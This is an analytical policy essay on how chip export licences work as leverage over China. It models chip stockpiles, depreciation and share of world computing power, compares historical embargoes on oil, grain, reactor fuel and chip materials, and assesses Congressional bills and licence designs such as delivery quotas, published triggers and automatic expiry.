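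To avoid a shortage after a cut-off, a buyer needs enough stock to cover all the time it spends testing replacements, plus half the time new deliveries take to rise steadily to the normal level. In 2019, a South Korean chipmaker that spent three months testing new hydrogen fluoride and six more building up deliveries would have needed six months' stock, which it could not easily have stored.

T also overstates how long the buyer can go without feeling pressure, because the buyer may ration its stock at once, as Huawei did with its phone chips. If the buyer has six months' stock and can replace 30 percent of normal use, the stock lasts about nine months at the normal rate of use. If it also cuts its use by 30 percent, the stock lasts 15 months, but it starts losing output on the first day.

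After a cut-off, a reactor can keep running until it has used the fuel inside it and any loads in store. Each load usually lasts a year or more. If the next refuelling is eight months away, each load lasts 18 months and the operator has two loads in store, the reactor can run for 8 + 2 × 18 = 44 months. With nothing in store, it can run for only eight. A supplier therefore has more influence just before a refuelling than just after one.

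### How much computing power remains

Chips leave service gradually, as they fail or their owners retire them. If the buyer starts with computing power K0 and loses it at a yearly rate δ, then t years after a cut-off it still has

K(t) = K0 × e^(−δt)

where e is about 2.718. Meanwhile, other countries keep adding chips. If the world total grows at a rate g, the buyer's share of it falls from s0 to

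s(t) = s0 × e^(−(δ + g)t)

Take δ = 0.10 and g = 0.80. After one year the buyer still has about 90 percent of its computing power, but its share of the world total has fallen to about 41 percent of what it was. (Both rates compound continuously, so g = 0.80 means that the world total grows by a factor of 2.2 in a year, not by 80 percent.)

### How long chips last

Recent failure rates are much lower than 10 percent a year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses records from Delta, an American research supercomputer whose operators replaced 0.36 percent of its Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of its H100s. These rates are based on only six replacements, and the H100 rate appears to rest on two of them.

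Higher failure rates are often based on interruptions rather than dead chips. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 220 stoppages caused by faults in the chips or their memory. That is about nine a year for every hundred chips, but Zeoli notes that most memory errors need only a small software repair and a restart.

Cooling affects how long chips last. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looks at Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95 percent of the chips lasted three years. After six years, over 90 percent still worked in the coolest positions, but only a little over 60 percent did in the warmest. Goedecke traces the common claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to a remark by an anonymous interviewee.

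For its own estimates, Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, between sources that imply anything from three to more than nine. It also assumes that most chips fail within a few years of that average, which suits short disputes better than the exponential formula does:

| Years after delivery | Chips left, exponential formula with δ = 0.20 | Chips left, Epoch AI's assumption |
|---|---|---|
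| 1 | 82% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 55% | 91% |
| 5 | 37% | 50% |

Both columns start from new chips with an average life of five years. The formula applies the same failure rate to new chips as to old ones, so it overstates what a buyer with new chips would lose during a dispute of a year or two.

Owners usually retire chips before they fail. Google shut down the last P100s in its cloud service in September 2026, about ten years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. France's Jean Zay supercomputer centre uses its chips intensively for five or six years, then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

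Companies assume shorter lives in their accounts. By 2023 the three largest American cloud companies had all settled on six years, SiliconANGLE reports. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) describes a dispute among investors over whether technology companies assume lives that are too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The dispute is about whether chips earn back their price, which matters less to a country that has already paid for its chips and cannot buy more.

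### Why a cut-off can keep old chips in service

The main reason to retire a working chip is electricity. The trends in speed and power use that Del Sozzo and colleagues report imply that Nvidia's chips perform about 55 percent more calculations per watt each year. A four-year-old chip therefore needs nearly six times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, every old chip takes up power that a better one could use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an old but working chip can become uneconomic to run once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for.

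This argument assumes that the owner or its competitors can buy new chips. Titan's operators, for example, closed a working machine because they could replace it with a better one. After a cut-off, owners and their competitors may not be able to buy new chips, and the shortage raises the price of computing, which makes old chips more worth running. A cut-off therefore lowers δ towards the rate at which chips physically fail.

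Estimates of how long chips stay useful for the most advanced work need the same qualification. For the five newest chip designs it could assess, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last known use to train one of the world's ten largest models. Nvidia introduced the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in 2022, so by that measure the family was near the end of its use for frontier training when China was seeking the H200 in 2026. But most developers in Epoch AI's data could move on to newer chips, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a country that cannot do so would keep using them.

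A buyer without new deliveries loses some flexibility. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), another study of Delta, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more chips than a job requires, to cover failures. An owner of 100,000 chips that could not order replacements might therefore plan jobs for 83,000 to 95,000 of them and keep the rest as spares.

### Falling behind without losing chips

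Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in computing capacity at a factor of 2.6, or g = 0.96.

The table applies the share formula to several retirement and growth rates. The last row assumes that world growth slows.

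| Retirement rate δ | Yearly growth of world total | Computing power left after one year | Share of world total after one year (start = 100) | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | × 2.2 | 90% | 41 | 7 |
| 0.01 | × 2.6 | 99% | 38 | 6 |
| 0.20 | × 2.6 | 82% | 31 | 3 |
| 0.01 | × 2.0 | 99% | 50 | 12 |

Nearly all of the fall in share comes from growth elsewhere. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.20 lowers the one-year figure only from 38 to 31. The three-year figures are much less certain because they depend on that growth continuing. Epoch AI notes that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion and is not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly after 2026.

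Whether the fall matters depends on what the chips are for. A company competing to train the best model may fall behind if its rivals have three times as many chips as before, but a hospital, phone company or army that uses a fixed number of chips for a fixed task loses almost nothing. Owners can also get more from the same chips with better software. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer hardware probably explains part of the difference, but software improvements would also help owners of old chips.

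### Adding domestic production

A country under a cut-off may still make chips itself. If it makes M a year, measured in computing power, its total becomes

K(t) = K0 × e^(−δt) + M × (1 − e^(−δt)) / δ

The second term counts the new chips, less those that have already left service.

As a rough example, ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 implies that, without rented chips, China has the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s for training its best models. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI counts each as about 0.77 of an H100, so M is about 460,000 H100 equivalents a year.

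With δ = 0.10, if imports stopped completely, China would have the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s after a year, 9 percent more than at the start. Its share of the world total would still fall to about 42 percent of its starting level, compared with 35 percent without domestic production. To keep its share, China would have to make chips equivalent to about 4.3 million H100s in that year, more than nine times Huawei's planned output of the 910C.

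The calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and Huawei's newer Ascend 950, so actual production could be considerably higher. It also treats chips as interchangeable, although developers may need time to move their software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

China's own chips were already important in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the first three quarters of that year, Huawei sold chips with more combined raw computing power than all the H20s Nvidia sold, though the H20's memory made it better suited to some work. Huawei has expanded since then, but its data centres still have far less computing capacity than the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

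### Short disputes and long ones

The loss from missing chip deliveries builds up slowly at first. Suppose a buyer normally adds F chips a year and a cut-off lasts Y years. At the end it is F × Y chips short. On average it has been short of half that number, so the computing work it has lost is

F × Y² / 2 chip-years

where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. If the buyer normally adds 300,000 chips a year, a six-month cut-off costs it 37,500 chip-years. A three-year cut-off lasts six times as long but costs 36 times as much, or 1.35 million chip-years.

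A country cut off from oil feels the loss suddenly, when its reserve runs out. If it has six months' reserve and no other supplier, a seven-month dispute can be disastrous. Over the same seven months, the chip buyer loses about 51,000 chip-years from a stock that may include millions of chips.

Stopping chip deliveries therefore works better as a strategic embargo to hold a rival back for years than as tactical linkage to win a concession in a dispute that lasts months. A short cut-off does the rival even less harm if the supplier sends the missing chips when it ends, though the supplier may lack the capacity.

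### Delivering the approved chips quickly or slowly

The rate of delivery determines how much a supplier can still withhold. For example, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China by May 2026, but few of them had reached the mainland by late 2026.

The chips' combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion if they were all H200s and 18.4 billion if they were all AMD MI325Xs. The records suggest a mixture. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), half of the 150,000 chips approved for Tencent were Nvidia's and half were AMD's. The ride-hailing company Didi had permission for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 from AMD. An even split across all the chips would give 16.2 billion TPP, equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s.

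Suppose the United States either delivers all the chips at once or spreads them evenly over three years, and then stops deliveries after the first year. Ignoring failures:

| | All at once | Evenly over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by the end of year one | 16.2 billion TPP | 5.4 billion TPP |
| Withheld by a cut-off at that point | None | 10.8 billion TPP |
| Computing work over three years, no cut-off | 48.5 billion TPP-years | 24.3 billion TPP-years |
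| Computing work over three years, with the cut-off | 48.5 billion TPP-years | 13.5 billion TPP-years |

With slow delivery, the cut-off would withhold about 587,000 chips, equivalent to about 680,000 H100s. That is more than a quarter of the 2.4 million in the earlier example, or about a year and a half of Huawei's planned 910C production. The threat shrinks as deliveries continue, with a third of the chips left to withhold after two years and none after three.

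Slow delivery also makes the sale less attractive to the buyer. Even if relations stay good, the buyer gets half as much computing work over the three years as it would from immediate delivery. The last chips would also be worth less, because at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, new chips in three years will be about four times as fast as today's, while the buyer would still be receiving H200s and MI325Xs.

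An ordinary BIS licence would not create this schedule, because the buyer can import the whole quantity in the first month if the supplier has the chips and both governments allow the shipment.

### When buying early pays

A buyer that fears a cut-off has to decide whether to buy before it needs the goods. For goods it would leave in storage, early buying pays if

c × L > financing + storage + obsolescence

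where c is the chance that a cut-off comes before the buyer would otherwise have bought, and L is what it would lose by going without.

Buying a $27,000 H200 a year early costs about $8,700 more than waiting. Financing at 8 percent costs $2,160, and storage and insurance at 1 percent cost $270. The other $6,230 is obsolescence. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the same computing power should cost about 23 percent less a year later. If going without the chip would cost the buyer $40,000, buying early makes sense when the chance of a cut-off is above 22 percent.

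The calculation changes if the buyer can install the chip immediately. Its earnings in the extra year, after electricity and other running costs, then count in favour of buying:

c × L + earnings > financing + storage + obsolescence

A chip that earns a net $1 an hour all year covers the $8,700 from those earnings alone, so a company with space and electricity would buy the chip even if it saw no risk of a cut-off. The risk mainly affects how many chips the company buys beyond what it can install, and how quickly it builds data centres for them.

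Waiting to buy AI chips is not always cheaper, even though chips become obsolete. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May because demand had outgrown supply. In mainland China, the asking price of H200 servers roughly tripled in a year. A company that had bought early would have made money even if deliveries had never stopped.

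Over longer periods, idle chips lose most of their value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports second-hand prices from eBay. By March 2026, an A100 sold for $1,900, 84 percent below its 2020 release price, and a V100 sold for $60, more than 99 percent below its 2018 price. These falls average about 27 and 48 percent a year, respectively. The price of stored oil might also have risen or fallen over the same time, but newer oil would not have made it obsolete.

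### How large a reserve to hold

For goods that stay in storage, economists can treat a reserve as insurance. Let a be the chance each year that a cut-off begins, m its average length in years, B the benefit of having one more unit during a cut-off, and h the cost of storing that unit for a year. If a cut-off is equally likely to end at any time, the chance that it lasts longer than T years is e^(−T/m). The buyer should add to its reserve until the last unit is only just worth storing:

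a × B × e^(−T/m) = h

This gives a reserve that covers

T = m × ln(aB/h) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If aB is smaller than h, the buyer should hold no reserve at all.

For example, suppose a unit costs $100 and is worth an extra $300 during a cut-off. The buyer puts the chance of a cut-off at 20 percent each year and expects it to last a year on average.

| Good | Yearly holding cost | Best reserve |
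|---|---|---|
| Oil or another stable good | $12 | 19 months |
| Chips in a warehouse | $32 | 7–8 months |
| Stable good from a more reliable supplier (5 percent risk) | $12 | 3 months |

The second row uses the H200's holding cost, about 32 percent of its price. The third shows how much a supplier's reputation matters. If a supplier has never used its licences to coerce buyers, they will hold small reserves, but once it does, they have reason to hold much larger ones.

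Shelf life also limits the size of a reserve. A sensible buyer uses its oldest stock first, so each unit sits in storage for about as long as the whole reserve would last. If photoresist keeps for six months, there is no use in holding more than six months' supply, however likely a cut-off is.

The risk of a cut-off is also fixed in the model, but the supplier will probably respond to the reserve. A large reserve may deter a cut-off, because the supplier can see that the buyer would outlast it. In that case the reserve is worth more than the formula implies. But starting to build a reserve may prompt the supplier to cut off supply sooner or ration its sales, as China did when it scrutinised large orders for rare earths.

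Companies also tend to hold smaller stocks than their government would like, because they count their own lost sales but not the stronger negotiating position that stocks give their country. This is a reason for governments to pay for reserves of oil or minerals. The Chinese government did the opposite with the H200 chip, restricting purchases that its companies wanted to make, partly to protect domestic chipmakers.

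### Comparing the goods

The table compares the goods in the earlier cases, along with rented computing power. Fresh reactor fuel can be stored for years, so the size of a buyer's reserve depends mostly on how much it can obtain and afford.

| Good | Storage or working life | Consumption | Substitutes after a cut-off | Parts and support | Can the supplier recover or disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
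| AI chips | Often 5–9 years in use | None; chips fail or age slowly | Slower or scarcer domestic chips; rented chips | Spare chips, networking equipment, software updates | No known way to disable them remotely |
| Rented computing power | Cannot be stored | Continuous | Other providers; owned chips | Provider handles them | Yes, access can end within minutes, but trained models remain |
| Oil | Years in tanks | Continuous | Other exporters, if they will sell | None | No |
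| Reactor fuel | Years | In steps, at each refuelling | Few suppliers, often with shared rules | Fuel must match the reactor | Only if the buyer hands it over |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Short in practice; needs special tanks and high purity | Continuous | New suppliers, after months of testing | Tanks and purification | No |
| Photoresists | About 3–6 months | Continuous | Few for the most advanced grades | Careful storage | No |
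| Heat-resistant rare-earth magnets | Years | One set for each product made | Few outside China | None | No |
| Chipmaking machines | Years in use | None, but parts wear out | Older or domestic machines | Regular replacement parts and servicing | Rarely, but withholding parts can slow them |

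## Why licences tighten faster than they loosen, and what designs could change that

A supplier can stop deliveries of chips, oil or magnets within days. In most of the eight cases, allowing them again took months or years, and trade often did not return to its earlier level.

### The eight cases compared

The table takes one main episode from each case. Tightening time runs from the first announcement until the restriction took effect, and loosening time from then until the government formally eased it.

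| Case | Trigger | Time to tighten | Time to loosen | Other suppliers | Buyer's reserve | Did trade recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oil for Japan, 1941 | Move into southern Indochina | About a week | Never | Britain and the Netherlands joined the cut-off | Probably a year or more | No; war followed |
| US grain for the Soviet Union, 1980 | Invasion of Afghanistan | Days | Nearly 16 months | Argentina, Canada and others | Livestock and some grain | Tonnage did, market share did not |
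| US reactor fuel for India, 1978–80 | 1974 nuclear test, then a new law | About two years | 28 years | France, later China and Russia | Small, under the 1963 agreement | No American sales by mid-2012 |
| Japanese chip materials for South Korea, 2019 | Wartime labour dispute | Three days | Three years and eight months | Taiwan and South Korean makers | Small for hydrogen fluoride | Partly |
| Chips for Huawei, 2019–20 | American security concerns | 16 months to a full cut-off | Never, apart from individual licences | SMIC and shell companies | Nine months to two years | Not for advanced chips |
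| Nvidia's H20 for China, 2025 | Tariff war and fear of military use | At once | About three months | Huawei, with limited output | Large installed stock | No; China discouraged purchases |
| Affiliates Rule and China's October controls, 2025 | Evasion by subsidiaries, then retaliation | At once for the US rule | About six weeks, by suspension | Few for rare earths | China kept foreign stocks small | Magnets mostly, heavy rare earths less |
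| Rented chips abroad, 2026 | Chinese use of overseas data centres | Three days; 90 for existing services | Not yet | Chinese chips, smaller clusters | None | Too early to tell |

Six of the eight restrictions began to have an effect within about a week, and only the H20 ban and the 2025 truce measures eased within a year. All eight are cases where licensing and diplomacy visibly conflicted, so they cannot give a reliable average.

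They also include exceptions in both directions. Tightening was slow when it needed an act of Congress, as with India, or when the first rule left a gap, as with Huawei. The Western allies loosened their technology controls on China for most of the 1980s because they all wanted the sales.

Japan and South Korea fit the pattern least well. Japan lifted its controls within a week of deciding to, and returned the rules almost exactly to their earlier form. The wait for a South Korean government willing to settle the labour dispute took more than three years.

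Loosening is slow mainly because leaders must first decide to do it and buyers must then be willing to come back. The law is rarely the obstacle. In the United States, the exemption that lets BIS tighten a rule without public comment also lets it loosen one just as quickly. According to The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*, leaders who lift a popular measure risk looking weak at home, and the costs a country has already borne become an argument for persisting. Governments that imposed a measure together may also have to agree to end it.

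### The assurance problem

A buyer that expects to lose its supplies whatever it does has no reason to concede. *When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly, 2025), the introduction to a book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threat believable make its promise of relief less believable. In the inequality from the first section, a tougher threat achieves nothing if it lowers p, the chance of deliveries after a concession, as much as it lowers q, the chance of deliveries after a refusal.

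Buyers can doubt the promise for several reasons. A government may attach many demands to one punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. An ally or a legislature may be able to punish the buyer anyway. Or the concession may reveal something that leads to further demands. In chip controls, for example, BIS has told data-centre companies that broke its 2023 rule to report themselves, but doing so gives BIS grounds to penalise them.

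To address these causes, Pauly suggests that a government tie each demand to a separate punishment, restrain or buy off anyone who might spoil the deal, and share what it already knows with the other side. Pauly examines these remedies in four disputes over nuclear programmes. South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they believed sanctions over apartheid would continue regardless. Iran accepted limits in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and after legislation had limited Congress's role in lifting them.

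Neither the Iranian nor the Libyan bargain lasted. The United States later withdrew from the Iran agreement, and American and British air power helped topple Muammar Gaddafi eight years after Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Iran had still negotiated after seeing what happened to Gaddafi, so past broken promises make it harder, but not impossible, to give credible assurances.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, applies the book's argument to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. On 28 August Ambassador Nomura offered concessions, including language on non-aggression close to what Washington had asked for in April. Roosevelt replied on 3 September with two more conditions. Nomura offered further concessions the next day, and the United States refused again. The talks resumed in November, and on the 26th the United States presented ten additional demands.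 Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo did not depend on what they did.

Pauly relies on the political scientist Dale Copeland for the claim that Roosevelt knew the September conditions would prevent a deal. That would fit what Welles told Cadogan in August, that the talks were a way to postpone war. But if Roosevelt was mainly trying to delay war, better assurances would not have produced a deal, because he was not yet seeking one.

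### What sanctions statistics measure

Research on sanctions covers far more cases than the history of licensing does, although most sanctions are broader than a licence requirement. The finding most relevant to the United States and China, from the political scientist Daniel Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), is that governments are more willing to use economic pressure against a country when they expect frequent conflict with it, but that target countries concede less when they expect frequent conflict. A concession may leave them weaker in the next dispute and encourage new demands.

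Drezner (1999) concludes in *The Sanctions Paradox* that states often sanction adversaries but seldom win much, whereas they hesitate to sanction allies but can obtain significant concessions from them. On this account, governments will most want to use conditional licensing with adversaries, where it is least likely to work. Japan and South Korea had more reason to expect cooperation from each other, but the concession still came only after South Korea changed presidents.

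How often coercion succeeds depends on what researchers count. Pauly cites three estimates for American threats, which put the success rate at 18, 29 or 31 percent. Two large datasets measure something else:

- The Global Sanctions Data Base has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its compilers use it in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025) to study Russia's trade with the countries that sanctioned it, and find a clear but relatively small average fall.
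- The International Sanctions Termination dataset covers 399 cases that were in force in 1990 or began later. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* reports that governments had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018.

Trade can fall and a sanction can end without the target country conceding anything. Reagan, for example, got nothing from the Soviet Union in return for lifting the grain embargo and the pipeline sanctions.

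Researchers can also disagree about a single case. Drezner writes in *How not to sanction* that the United Nations sanctions on Iraq between the Gulf wars were crippling but produced no observable concessions. Pauly writes that Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, then stopped cooperating when Saddam Hussein decided that nothing would end the sanctions. A dataset would record the case as a failure if success meant full compliance, but might not if partial compliance were enough.

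The eight licensing cases also have a selection bias, since each involves a restriction that a government carried out. They would not include a concession that China made quietly to avoid a new chip rule. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so when it hears the threat. Suppose a government makes 100 threats and 30 countries give way at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 70, and 14 of them concede later. The success rate is 20 percent for sanctions imposed but 44 percent for all threats.

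The correction has limits, because some of the low estimates Pauly cites are for threats and so should already include countries that gave way early. Governments also presumably never make many of the threats that would fail.

### Congress and the chip companies

Congress is the most likely obstacle for an American President who wants to loosen licences. Members of both parties have spent more than a year trying to reduce the administration's freedom to license chips for China.

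The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that suppliers wanted to sell to China. It passed the Senate in October 2025 but was dropped from the annual defence bill after the White House opposed it, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Nvidia led the lobbying against it. The January 2026 rule on the H200 included a milder form of the idea, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

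The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. Brian Mast, its sponsor in the House, set out a detailed version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the defence bill in June. Under that text:

- BIS would have to send Congress each proposed chip licence for China 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it did so between 10 July and 7 September;
- BIS would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly;
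- all existing licences for such chips would end;
- BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy, for which the text sets no deadline;
- BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for many less powerful chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026.

BIS could not change the technical thresholds until two years after Congress received the strategy.

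Congress could stop an individual licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which a President could veto. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Congress has used the same procedure for arms sales since 1976. The certification would probably be the harder obstacle. Where a country's law requires companies to help its security services, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions addressed that requirement.

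Nothing in the bill's June text lets Congress grant a licence or stops the President from refusing one, so the bill would delay only the loosening of controls. This contradicts the conservative activist Laura Loomer's objection that it would let a Democratic House approve sales to China or delay a crackdown.

The bill has since come close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to be included in the defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The package would also include the Chip Security Act and a bill on chipmaking machines. Faisal (2026) says in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the 30-day review of other chip licences remains.

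Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published three days before Eastland's report, called the revised ban permanent. Negotiators may have shortened it, or 18 months may be the earliest that officials could change its scope.

Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump wants its military spending too much to refuse to sign it.

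Companies also weaken the link between licensing and diplomacy, and not always by pushing for more sales. Nvidia lobbied for the H200 approvals, then decided on its own to stop shipping the chips. On 30 November 2026, it said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' locations for American audits. Diplomats cannot easily offer China relief from a policy set by Nvidia.

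### The case against bargaining

Many of the bills' supporters think chip controls should never have been negotiable. Eastland reports that Warren's summary of the three measures begins "Don't send chips to China". On this view, a promise to buy soybeans or approve magnet licences cannot justify selling chips, because the chips will last longer than the promise.

The H20 restriction shows how bargaining can damage a control even when the government meant it seriously. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published in July 2025, distinguishes "foundational" controls, which hold back China's chipmaking and AI, from "transactional" ones, which exist to be traded. American officials first justified the H20 restriction on security grounds, but in July they said it had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that it was lifted in return for access to rare-earth magnets,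 although Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". China could conclude that it can get chips by restricting mineral exports.

A government that never bargains over licences cannot offer looser ones as a reward. Rhodium describes a "sliding scale" that would avoid bargaining by raising American limits as Chinese chips improve. This would keep Nvidia competitive, but it would tie loosening to China's technical progress instead of its conduct. Rhodium points out that China would have another reason to support its own chipmakers, since each advance would force the United States to loosen further.

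The objection to bargaining over controls is strongest for chips and the machines that make them, because a sale is hard to reverse and its effects last for years. It is weaker for rented access or a suspended blacklist rule, because the supplier can reimpose the restriction without recovering any goods. The worst arrangement presents the same control as both fixed and negotiable, so the buyer cannot tell which it is, as happened with the pipeline sanctions.

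### Delivery quotas

A licence could limit how many chips a supplier may deliver each quarter instead of approving a total. If BIS had spread deliveries of the nearly 880,000 chips it approved for China evenly over three years, it could still have withheld two-thirds of them after the first year. Instalments also help with assurance, because the buyer risks only a small concession before it sees whether the next delivery arrives.

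A quota delays the buyer's access to computing power, but it also needs a rule for missed deliveries. China held up H200 imports for months, which DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* attributes to an internal debate about dependence on American technology. If unused quotas accumulate, the buyer can later take them all at once, and the supplier loses control of the pace. If they expire, the buyer may see the loss as a broken promise.

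Quotas do not protect either side from someone who wants to wreck the arrangement. The June text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have cancelled a three-year quota schedule in its first year, however well China had behaved.

Chip sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia show how instalments might work with friendlier buyers. A preliminary agreement between the United States and the UAE in May 2025 would reportedly have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. The first licences depended on matching Emirati investment in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

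The first deliveries were much smaller and went mostly through American companies. Microsoft said that month that it had computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400.

G42's approval covered about a third of what the preliminary agreement would have given it in a year, so it already resembled a first instalment. Officials could divide it further, for example by releasing 35,000 chips in five lots of 7,000, with an inspection of each lot before the next is released. If relations broke down after two lots, G42 would have 14,000 chips and the United States would have withheld the other 21,000.

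Investment is a poor condition for releasing the next lot of chips. It is easy to measure, but a buyer could meet the target even if earlier chips have leaked to China, which is the security concern. The condition also leaves the UAE needing assurance from Washington, because once it has built a factory or data centre in America, it cannot take the money back if Washington delays the chips. Alternating smaller investments with smaller deliveries would leave each side less exposed.

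The AI OVERWATCH Act could weaken licensing in the Gulf while tightening it for China. The June text would exempt "trusted" American companies from the usual licence requirements when they send chips to most countries, as long as they keep control of the chips and have no more than half of their computing power abroad. A company such as Microsoft might then send chips to the UAE without a licence. The American government could not hold up those chips by delaying a licence, and would have to rely on its influence over the company instead.

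### Short licences

Six-month licences, like those China reportedly issued for rare earths, let officials respond to the buyer's conduct without taking the more hostile step of revoking a licence. Relations can change several times during the four years of an ordinary BIS licence.

As with rare earths, a short licence term does little without a limit on quantity. It also weakens the promise of relief, and if an overworked official renews a licence late, the delay may look like a threat.

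Six-month licences would be especially awkward under the AI OVERWATCH Act. If every renewal counted as a new licence, three years of trade would require six reviews by Congress, each giving opponents another chance to object and Nvidia another chance to lobby.

Frequent checks can also reduce the supplier's influence. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that each added layer of monitoring gives the buyer another reason to rely on its own technology, which shortens the time the supplier has any influence over the buyer.

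### Published triggers

The most direct answer to the assurance problem is for a government to state in advance what will stop deliveries and what will restart them. Some statistical evidence supports this. Using the dataset on how sanctions end, Attia and Grauvogel find that clear requirements for ending a sanction shorten its expected duration, while changes in the sender's goals lengthen it. Selection may explain part of this, since governments may find it easier to write clear requirements for disputes they expect to settle.

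Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. The agency, not a rival government, would judge every country by the same published test, so access would depend on AI safety rather than on relations with Washington. The system might take years or decades to build.

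A trigger for an ordinary diplomatic bargain would be narrower. The United States might release each quarter's chips if Chinese customs data showed at least 1,500 tonnes of magnets going to American buyers, roughly the August 2026 rate. China could meet that target with ordinary magnets while holding back the heat-resistant ones that car makers lack. It could also miss the target because American factories had ordered less.

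Publishing the trigger can also make it harder for a government to concede. Japan and South Korea avoided an explicit exchange by presenting the return to normal licensing as the result of a finding that South Korea's export controls had improved. A Chinese leader may be able to approve more magnet licences quietly, but not if it looks like obeying an American schedule. The governments could share the trigger privately, but then Congress and the companies would not know what the administration had promised.

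### Automatic expiry

Governments can set a restriction to lapse on a fixed date unless officials renew it. Leaders then don't have to take the political risk of lifting it, and inaction favours the buyer. Under the stay of the Affiliates Rule, by contrast, the restriction returns if nobody acts. Attia and Grauvogel argue in *Easier In Than Out* that expiry dates and review clauses make governments regularly reassess whether a measure is still useful.

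The best evidence on expiry dates comes from the United Nations. *Termination of sanctions* (Portela, 2025) finds that the dates set by the Security Council have made its sanctions easier to end and reduced fears that they would last for ever. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a renewal, so its sanctions may lapse. BIS, by contrast, could renew an American control by publishing a notice, and a buyer that had seen several renewals would stop paying attention to the expiry date.

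A buyer may also wait for a control to expire instead of conceding. An accidental lapse could undermine the control, because chips delivered during the gap would stay in use after it returned. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of memory in the month before the 2024 controls took full effect, so even a short gap could matter if a supplier had stock ready.

Portela also describes a habit of keeping some measures in place after the main dispute ends. The rare-earth licensing that China introduced in April 2025 has similarly stayed in force through a truce that suspended China's October controls, and it has no expiry date.
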